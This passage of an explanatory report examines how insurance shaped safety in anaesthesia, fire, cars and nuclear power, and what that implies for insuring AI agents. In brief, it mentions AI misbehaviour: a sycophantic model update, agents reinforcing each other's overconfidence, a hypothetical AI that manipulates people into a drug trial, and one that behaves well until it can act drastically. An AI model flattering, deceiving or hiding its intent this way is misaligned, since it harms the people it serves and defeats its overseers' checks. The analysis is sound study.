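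The project turned its findings into recommended practices, and doctors who adopted them paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. By the 1990s the death rate had fallen to about 1 in 100,000. Premiums also fell compared with those of other doctors, even though the average payment per claim rose.

Trout and colleagues take the death rates from a medical journal and the discounts from a patient safety foundation, so these figures don't depend on insurers' own accounts. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the project. It began only in the mid-1980s, so some of the fall in death rates since the 1970s probably happened before it. Also in the 1980s, hospitals adopted devices that continuously measure the oxygen in a patient's blood and the carbon dioxide in their breath. Better drugs and training presumably helped too. The claims files could show which accidents better monitoring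 would have prevented, and this may have sped up its adoption, but doctors had strong reasons of their own to want it.

Death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims in the 1970s to 32% in the 1990s, but this doesn't by itself show that serious claims became rarer. The share would have fallen by the same amount if serious claims had stayed at 56 while minor ones rose from 44 to 119. The fall in the death rate is better evidence because it is measured per patient.

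Anaesthetists' closer monitoring of patients outlasted the high premiums that prompted it. Once the profession had made close monitoring its standard, an anaesthetist who skipped it could lose a lawsuit or a job, whatever the insurer charged.

### Electrical fires

In 1894 property insurers, worried about fires caused by electrical equipment, founded Underwriters Laboratories. The laboratory wrote safety standards, tested products against them and certified those that passed. Its mark became a common test of whether a building's equipment was insurable, and retailers came to expect it too. The National Fire Protection Association, which insurers also formed, drafted electrical codes that require certain equipment to be certified by an approved body. Ben-Shahar and Logue, writing for the Cato Institute, say that builders, courts and lawmakers accepted many fire standards that insurers had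 developed.

Fire is probably the strongest example of insurers shaping an entire industry, but it is harder to say how many fires they prevented. In a recent example from Trout and colleagues, Underwriters Laboratories studied a new type of circuit breaker, which cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking, and published a standard for it in 1996. The national electrical code required these breakers in 1999. Engineers at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a government agency, estimated that they could prevent at least half of electrical fires. House fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

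That is a fall of about 27% in 23 years. Electrical codes mainly affect new homes and most people live in older ones, which explains part of the gap between 27% and the engineers' estimate. But other kinds of house fire also became less common, so the breakers can't account for the whole 27%. Insurers no longer fund Underwriters Laboratories, so the fall is better evidence of the lasting value of an institution they founded than of anything a modern insurer does.

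Insurers still use prices to encourage fire safety. A unit of Verisk scores communities on their fire brigades, emergency communications and water supply, and homeowners in better-rated places pay lower premiums. A homeowner can't improve these services alone, so the incentive works only if residents press their local government. Companies face a similar problem with AI agents when one department pays the premium and another sets the agents' permissions.

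### Crash ratings and rollover injuries

American motor insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars, publishes the ratings and studies how to make vehicles safer. Trout and colleagues report that the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from the 2010 to 2016 model years than in cars from 1995 to 1999. They attribute much of the improvement to design changes that the institute's ratings prompted.

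The 27% comes from a traffic safety journal study whose title lists stronger roofs, curtain and side airbags and "other safety improvements". Federal rules on roofs and airbags also tightened over the period, so manufacturers would have had to make some of these changes even without the ratings. The effects of the ratings and the rules are hard to separate because they reinforced each other. When manufacturers redesigned cars to earn better ratings, regulators could raise the legal minimum, and the institute then made its tests harder.

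Trout and colleagues also say insurers contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile driven over the twentieth century. The case for insurance is much weaker here, because the institute was founded after the Second World War and can't explain the earlier part of the fall. Better roads, seat belts and emergency medicine account for much of the rest.

The crash ratings worked mainly by helping buyers identify safer cars, rather than through premiums, and manufacturers competed for those buyers. Insurers also lobbied for laws requiring airbags. A public score for AI agents could work as the ratings did. For example, it could show how often each product made unauthorised payments in a standard test, and vendors would want to improve their scores whether or not their customers had insurance. But the score would describe only the product as sold. It couldn't measure how much money a deployer lets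 its agent send, just as crash ratings can't measure how fast people drive.

### Conditions that recur, and whether AI agents meet them

Insurers seem to have achieved the most where losses were frequent and had a clear cause, insurers shared data, a remedy existed, and customers could not easily avoid insurers' requirements. Trout and colleagues accept that such results "are not the default" and attribute this to competition between insurers.

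| Condition | Cyber | Anaesthesia | Electrical fire | Cars | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent losses with a clear cause | Frequent, but causes often hidden | Yes, across many doctors | Yes | Yes | Many small errors, few claims |
| Shared data | Major insurers, from 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly any |
| Known remedy | Yes, but insurers required it late | Better monitoring | Certified equipment | Safer designs | Yes for payments and deletions, less so for advice |
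| Customer can't easily avoid it | Most small firms go uninsured | Doctors need malpractice cover | Codes and retailers demand certification | Ratings and laws apply to all major makers | Only vendors whose customers demand cover |

Frequent claims help an insurer tell whether a customer is careful or just lucky. Ben-Shahar and Logue describe compulsory insurance for workplace injuries, where an employer's premium depends partly on its own record of claims. They cite direct evidence that this has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. A small employer that averages one injury every two years will have a clean year 61% of the time, or 78% if it halves the risk. An insurer learns little from one clean year, so it can't change the premium much. An AI agent that makes 500 small refund errors a year produces plenty of evidence, but none of the errors exceeds the deductible, so an insurer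 would have to collect error logs to use that evidence.

Insurers could share data on agents more easily than data on cyberattacks. Trout and colleagues point out that an agent's rate of false answers doesn't help an attacker or identify a customer, whereas a description of a company's weak defences might. Major cyber insurers formed their data-sharing partnership, CyberAcuView, only in 2021, more than two decades after the first cyber policies. AI insurers have much less time, since their data go out of date within months.

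The remedies for the worst agent errors are already fairly clear. Trout and colleagues mention a "rule of two", under which an agent may have no more than two of three powers: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and sending information out or making important changes. The online shop's refund agent has all three, since it reads customers' complaints, looks up their orders and pays them. To follow the rule, the shop would probably find it easiest to remove the power to pay, and a clerk would have to issue refunds again. An insurer could check most of this from a list of the agent's permissions, much as it can check whether a company uses multi-factor authentication.

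The last condition is the furthest from being met. An anaesthetist usually needs malpractice insurance to work in a hospital, but a shop can use an agent without AI insurance, so it can turn down an insurer that demands the rule of two. Vendors whose large customers insist on a certificate have less choice. The record of older risks therefore gives more reason to expect that vendors will make safer products than that the companies using them will tighten permissions.

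Even if insurers persuaded the shop to restore its clerk, the shop might not keep the clerk for long. The practices that lasted in these older cases were mostly built into equipment, laws or professional standards, and cost little to keep. A clerk has to be paid every year, so if competition between insurers later cut the discount below the clerk's wages, the shop would be better off letting the agent pay refunds alone. A $500 cap in the payment software requires no wages, so it is more likely to survive a fall in premiums, especially if the vendor sets it by default.

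## Rare, severe and correlated losses

Anaesthetists and car insurers could learn from accidents because accidents were frequent. An AI agent's worst mistake may happen once in decades, and may cost more than the company using the agent is worth. For example, a payments company with $100 million in assets might let an agent move money out of its clients' accounts. The agent's ordinary errors cost a few thousand dollars each, but its worst error could cost the clients $10 billion. An insurer that sees many small errors can raise the premium, but it has less information about the $10 billion loss and less reason to care about most of it.

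### Losses that leave no claims history

Insurers usually enter a new market by selling small policies and adjusting the price as claims arrive. Trout argues that this "wait and see" approach is not feasible for new catastrophic risks, and that insurers typically leave the market instead. Insurers would also learn little by waiting. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, an insurer has a 90% chance of seeing none in ten years. If the yearly chance is 5%, it still has a 60% chance of seeing none. Ten years without a disaster are therefore weak evidence that the yearly risk is 1% rather than 5%. Selling more policies doesn't help if one event would hit all of them, because the insurer has still observed only ten years.

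Past averages can also mislead when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning a few very large losses make up most of the total. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about fifty times as much as WannaCry did the same year. An insurer with only WannaCry in its records would have set its prices far too low.

Some losses appear long after the mistake. Workers who breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later, too late for higher premiums to change what their employers had done. A coding agent might leave a software flaw that nobody exploits for years. Trout and colleagues expect shorter delays with AI, because companies rebuild much of the technology every few months.

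An insurer with no past claims to study has to work out how an accident would happen, and nuclear insurers offer the best evidence that this is possible. Trout cites a 1981 study that used their premiums to infer how often they expected serious damage to a reactor core. The result was about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, whereas a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. But premiums always include a charge for uncertainty on top of expected claims, so the insurers may have been closer partly because of that charge rather than because they understood the risk better.

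Trout concludes that insurers price rare risks fairly well, but fail badly with those they haven't thought of. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and handled COVID-19 reasonably well. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Insurers would therefore benefit from describing possible agent disasters in detail now, even if their first estimates were poor.

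### Where the insurer and the company stop caring

The payments company could have a second person approve every large batch of transfers. Say this costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of the $10 billion loss from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The clients' expected losses fall by $9 million a year, so the approver is worth hiring. But the company is judgment-proof for most of this harm, because it can lose only its $100 million, or 1% of the total. The approver therefore saves it just $90,000 a year. If the company also has a $50 million policy, about the highest limit that sellers advertise for AI cover, the approver saves the insurer $45,000 a year. Together, the company and the insurer save $135,000 a year, far less than the approver costs.

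A safeguard that makes a disaster smaller is worth even less to the insurer and the company than one that makes it less likely. If the company capped the agent's daily transfers so that the worst case fell from $10 billion to $1 billion, the insurer would still pay its full $50 million and the company would still go bankrupt. The clients would lose $9 billion less, but the premium wouldn't reflect that. An insurer with a low limit cares how likely a disaster is, but not how far the losses exceed the limit, which is mostly what a cap on transfers affects.

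In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil applies this reasoning to AI developers. He argues that a company facing a harm large enough to bankrupt it and exhaust its insurance has "no further reason to care" about making the harm worse.

Trout expected this to be the main problem at the leading developers too, but concluded that it was not. He asked whether they could pay $20 billion, which he takes to be about the most cover insurers can assemble for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2025 it was less clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could pay, because that depended on whether their investors would put in more money after a disaster. Trout thinks the race for market share and the overconfidence of young companies distort developers' decisions more than limits on their ability to pay do. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI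 or xAI would act much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash.

Most companies that deploy agents are much smaller, more like the payments company, and there is strong evidence that limited assets make such businesses less careful. Trout cites studies that found this effect in polluting industries, including one on drilling firms that also suggests compulsory insurance can help.

### One fault, many policyholders

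Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run about 60% of the cloud computing that agents depend on. A fault at one of these suppliers could therefore lead to claims from thousands of policyholders at once, which insurers call accumulation risk.

In 2025, OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o to be more agreeable, and withdrew the update about a week later because many users found it sycophantic. If a similar update made refund agents too eager to please, every shop using the model could overpay customers in the same week. A flaw in a shared tool can affect many companies at once. Researchers found one that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. An appeal ruling that widened liability for agents' errors would also raise expected claims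 on many policies together.

Trout and colleagues say that no shared flaw of this kind has yet produced a major loss, and that security researchers found most of the known flaws before criminals used them at scale. They also point out that many software firms keep a second provider's model ready as a backup. A backup helps when a model stops working, but it helps much less when the model keeps running and makes bad decisions, because the firm has no signal to switch.

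A clerk who checks large refunds is unlikely to share a fault in the agent's model. Human approval is therefore more valuable when such a fault affects many agents at once than you would expect from the agent's everyday error rate. An AI reviewer built on the same model might approve the refunds it was meant to stop.

Agents can also cause shared losses by influencing each other. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which two agents each correctly judged a message to be a scam, then agreed with each other instead of checking and became overconfident about the system they were watching. On a larger scale, feedback between agents might resemble a bank run or a sudden crash caused by trading programs. Trout and colleagues roughly estimate that no more than fifty people in the world study such failures full time.

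The permissions a single shop gives its agents hardly affect this last risk, so the shop's premium can do little to reduce it. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers support "circuit breakers", which would slow down or isolate whole groups of agents behaving strangely, much as stock exchanges halt trading. These would limit autonomy directly, whatever each company paid for insurance, but they would need the cooperation of developers and cloud firms.

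### Why selling more policies does not help

Insurers normally cope with uncertainty by pooling risks. One shop's losses are hard to predict, but the average loss of 10,000 unconnected shops is fairly steady. Pooling fails when the shops share a fault, and *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* explains why mathematically.

Imagine two kinds of year. In an ordinary year the average loss per policy is m₀. In a systemic year, which happens with probability q, a shared fault raises it to m₁. Within either kind of year, one policyholder's losses are independent of another's. If s² is the typical variance of one policyholder's loss within a year, the variance of the average loss across N policies has two parts:

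Variance of the average = s² ÷ N + q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)²

The first part comes from individual luck, and it shrinks towards zero as the insurer sells more policies. The second comes from not knowing which kind of year it will be. With a very large pool, the average loss is almost exactly m₀ with probability 1 − q and almost exactly m₁ with probability q. A quantity that takes two values with those probabilities has a variance of q(1 − q) times the squared gap between them. This term does not depend on N, so selling more policies does not reduce it.

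Suppose q is 1% and the average loss is $10,000 in an ordinary year and $1 million in a systemic one. The long-run average is then 0.99 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $19,900. The standard deviation tends to √0.0099 × $990,000, or about $98,500. The table assumes that individual losses within a year have a standard deviation of $100,000.

| Policies sold | Standard deviation of the average loss, no shared fault | With a 1% chance of a shared fault |
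|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $140,400 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $99,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $98,500 |

An insurer with 10,000 of these policies that charged only the long-run average would collect $199 million a year. It would pay about $100 million in an ordinary year and $10 billion in a systemic one. Because a systemic year has a 1% chance of happening, the European 99.5% solvency test would require the insurer to hold about $9.8 billion in capital. If investors wanted an 8% return on that capital, the premium would rise by about $78,400 per policy to roughly $98,300, against an average loss of $19,900. If the fault were expected only once in 250 years, the 99.5% test alone would not require any capital for it, and the insurer could sell cheap policies that it could not honour if the fault occurred.

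If insurers priced shared faults accurately, companies would have a strong incentive to limit autonomy. Suppose every policyholder capped its agent's transactions, so that the average loss in a systemic year fell from $1 million to $100,000. The standard deviation would fall to about $9,000, and the same calculation would give a premium of about $18,000. That discount of $80,000 a year would interest almost any finance director, but insurers don't usually offer this choice. According to Trout and colleagues, they now manage accumulation with exclusions and with coverage limits in the tens of millions of dollars, which protect the insurer whatever permissions the customer gives its agent.

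Xu and colleagues conclude that shared losses require limits, exclusions, reinsurance or public support as well as better pricing of individual tasks.

### Excluding failures of the underlying model

Insurers can remove the shared risk by excluding losses that start with the model's supplier, such as an outage or a defect in the model itself. Trout and colleagues recommend this for now, comparing it to clauses that exclude losses from interruptions at a company's suppliers. They think such exclusions are easy to draft but hard to apply, because an insurer often can't tell whether the model or the customer's settings caused a loss.

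Suppose the online shop's agent begins to approve refunds that it should reject. The provider updated the model on Monday, and on Tuesday the shop rewrote the agent's instructions and raised its refund cap to $5,000. The insurer blames the model and refuses to pay, while the shop blames its own instructions, since the policy covers mistakes in them. To settle the dispute, they would need a record of which model version handled each request, what instructions it received and which tools it used. Ideally they would also replay the same requests on the old version, but the provider may have withdrawn it.

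Insurers and reinsurers could also disagree about how many events occurred. Billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. The same question could arise about a faulty update that harms a thousand customers in different ways over several weeks.

Trout and colleagues describe the excluded losses as ones that no single customer can control. The shop can limit the damage, though, by capping how much the agent may pay out, even if it can't stop the provider from releasing a bad update. An upstream exclusion therefore gives a solvent shop a good reason to keep its cap low, provided the shop knows about the clause. It gives much less incentive to a shop that would go bankrupt. The shop could also try to recover its loss from the provider, but standard contracts usually limit recovery to a year's fees.

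Xu and colleagues would instead vary the terms by type of loss. A deletion clearly recorded in the logs would get ordinary cover. In harder cases, such as bad advice, the customer would pay a share of each loss. Failures caused by a shared model update would fall under a separate layer of cover with its own funding. The customer would still need good records and would keep some insurance against its provider's mistakes.

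### What AI developers can insure

Model developers face the same problem on a larger scale. Trout expects their errors and omissions, general liability and cyber policies to cover most of the small losses seen so far, such as those from false answers and copyright claims. He is almost certain that the same policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. These policies also pay much less for any single error than their headline limits suggest.

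Anthropic warned in its October 2026 prospectus for a stock market listing that its current insurance policies may not provide "sufficient coverage" for the "scale of harm" from a catastrophic AI-related incident, and that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover it (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also disclosed rising costs for directors and officers insurance, and uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The cyber chief of the insurer Liberty called the warning "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*).

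Companies list many remote dangers in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that an insurer refused to cover Anthropic. It does fit Trout's estimate that the largest single policies are in the low billions of dollars. The company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is firmer evidence that cover is limited, because Sellers reports that insurance did not pay all of it. Copyright claims are a familiar risk, and the settlement was less than a tenth of the $20 billion that Trout considers the upper limit of commercial cover.

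Anthropic has continued to sell its models despite missing insurance cover. CSIS warns that insurers' withdrawal from AI threatens to slow innovation and adoption, but Anthropic appears to be an exception because it can raise billions from investors. Its customers may be less able to operate without insurance.

### What nuclear insurance did before an accident

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring a new technology that could cause an enormous accident. American utilities largely refused to build reactors until they could get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 helped solve this by making one party responsible for an accident, requiring insurance, and sharing the losses among three groups. According to Trout and colleagues, private insurers now pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government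 pays the rest.

In a $10 billion accident, the other reactor operators would therefore have to help pay about $9.5 billion. Each has a strong reason to worry about a careless operator anywhere in the country, whereas the clients alone would bear most of the payments company's $10 billion loss. Because of this shared interest, the operators set up a mutual insurer that they own, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. They also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which they inspect each other's plants, partly with engineers on loan from member companies.

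The private insurers also monitor safety before an accident, through their joint pool, American Nuclear Insurers. Its nuclear engineers inspect each plant, and it adds surcharges for poor results. Trout reports that the insurers' ratings broadly agree with the government regulator's and with the institute's safety index, which is usually private. So the engineers seem to detect real differences between plants.

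Of the arrangements in use, American nuclear insurance seems the most likely to restrain risky conduct in advance. But it developed alongside federal licensing and safety rules, so it is hard to tell how much the insurers contributed. The insurers have also kept their own exposure small, as the maximum cover they offer has hardly grown since 1957 after inflation. AI agents would also be harder to inspect than reactors, because inspectors can visit every American reactor, while businesses run enormous numbers of agents and can change one in minutes.

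Weil objects to the Act's cap on the industry's liability. He argues that a cap makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims, because operators have no financial reason to prevent damage above the cap. He thinks the Act and the safety rules together almost entirely stifled nuclear power, whereas Trout and colleagues credit the Act with nurturing it. Both may be right, since the Act persuaded utilities to build reactors and later rules made building them slow and expensive. A similar scheme for AI might first increase the number of powerful agents in use, and restrain them only if it came with inspections and rules.

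### A mandate for the largest developers

Trout similarly wants the government to require a few leading AI developers to each carry roughly $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes, including harms that insurers normally exclude. Developers could not meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer that covers only the company that owns it, because a captive would be unlikely to challenge its parent's decisions.

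He expects insurers might sell a few hundred million dollars of this cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, compared with roughly $1 million to $9 million for the same amount of ordinary technology errors and omissions insurance. He doubts they would sell cover much beyond $500 million. The government would then encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers set up a joint pool with higher prices if the developers did not.

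The requirement is deliberately narrow. Trout expects that if the government made many developers and deployers carry about $100 million of coverage each, insurers would compete on price and wait for claims, and the largest firms would insure themselves. A mutual with a few members and billions at stake would have to study the risk before any claims came in. It could inspect its members, borrow their engineers and refuse to cover a model it considered unsafe.

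A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would restrain its members before an accident, but it could influence the companies that use their agents only through the product's design. For example, the mutual might require developers to sell agents that cannot move large sums until the customer sets a cap. A payments company could then set the cap at $1 billion, because it would not be a member and would not pay for any resulting losses.

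The mutual would also have no financial stake in the part of a loss above its limit, which at $2 billion is a fifth of the payments company's worst case. Under negligence law, it could even have a reason to keep safety standards low, because courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry. If one member adopted a better safeguard, a court might find the others careless for not having it, and the mutual would insure them all. Trout therefore thinks insurance works better with strict liability, under which following the industry's usual practice is no defence.

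### Catastrophe bonds and government backstops

An insurer can pass part of a catastrophic risk to investors by selling a catastrophe bond. Investors might put $100 million into a trust and receive high interest. If the disaster named in the bond happens, the trust pays the insurer's claims, and otherwise the investors get their money back. The money is certain to be available, but tying it up is expensive. Such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

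Some researchers hope that the price of these bonds would reveal how likely investors think an AI disaster is. If the interest on one developer's bond jumped after a safety failure, its managers would have a public measure of how investors judged their conduct. Trout and colleagues are doubtful, because investors know much less than developers, and someone would still have to assess the risk before anyone could sell the bond. Bond investors would be unlikely to inspect an agent or ask who approves its payments, so a bond on its own mostly provides money after a disaster.

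Government backstops have a similar weakness, as the history of terrorism insurance shows. Before September 2001, American insurers covered terrorism in standard business policies at no extra cost, much as most now cover AI agents. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards, they excluded terrorism or raised prices, and Trout reports that the premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, which grounded aircraft and halted major projects. The government then created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, a federal backstop that brought private insurers back.

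Insurers might suddenly withdraw cover after an AI disaster. That would restrain the use of agents only after the damage was done, and a shop that had kept its clerk would lose cover along with one that had dismissed its clerk. Trout and colleagues think a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years, partly because cover would disappear.

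A backstop would soften that shock but wouldn't make anyone more careful beforehand. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. A fund that charges everyone the same doesn't reward care either. The American oil spill fund, for example, relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel, so careful shippers pay the same rate as careless ones.

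The government could attach conditions to its support, such as security requirements or premiums that depend on risk. For AI agents, it might require a person to approve payments above a certain size. The restraint would then come from the rule, which the government could impose without insuring anyone. A backstop would give companies something in return for accepting the rule.

One part of the terrorism programme applies before any loss occurs. Each year the Federal Insurance Office, part of the US Treasury, asks insurers to model a particular attack. Trout and colleagues suggest choosing one that involves AI, which would cost little and could lead insurers to find out which of their customers depend on the same AI models.

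### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes adding punitive damages after a near miss, so that companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. His example is an AI system that struggles to find volunteers for a drug trial and manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The court would order the company to compensate them and to pay punitive damages for the larger danger that the system's deceit revealed.

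Punitive damages for near misses work only if near misses are common enough. Suppose there are N near misses for every catastrophe, and a catastrophe would cause harm H, for which no court could collect damages afterwards. Adding H ÷ N to the damages for each near miss makes the company face the whole expected harm. For the payments company, H is $10 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, each costs an extra $10 million, which the company can pay. If there are only ten, each costs an extra $1 billion, ten times its assets, and the incentive largely disappears. Weil uses the same two ratios to show that punitive damages could address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but only ten times with ten.

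This proposal could restrain autonomy in advance. It could apply to a deployer as well as a developer if courts held that the deployer had created the risk. The payments company would have a reason to cap its agent's transfers after its first lawsuit over a misdirected payment, or sooner if it followed news about other companies. An insurer covering the damages would have a reason to ask about the cap.

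Courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Companies would also have more reason to hide near misses and to settle them quietly. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that his approach fails for dangers that give no warning. It also does little about harms with long chains of causes, and developers might move to countries with weaker laws. The hardest case would be an AI system that behaved well until it could do something drastic, since there would be no smaller harm to take to court.

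Punitive damages would also make insurance harder to sell. Trout and colleagues note that limiting or barring them would make liability more insurable, while Weil wants courts to award more of them. A legislature that allowed more punitive damages out of concern about the worst accidents would have to accept that some AI companies could no longer buy a policy.
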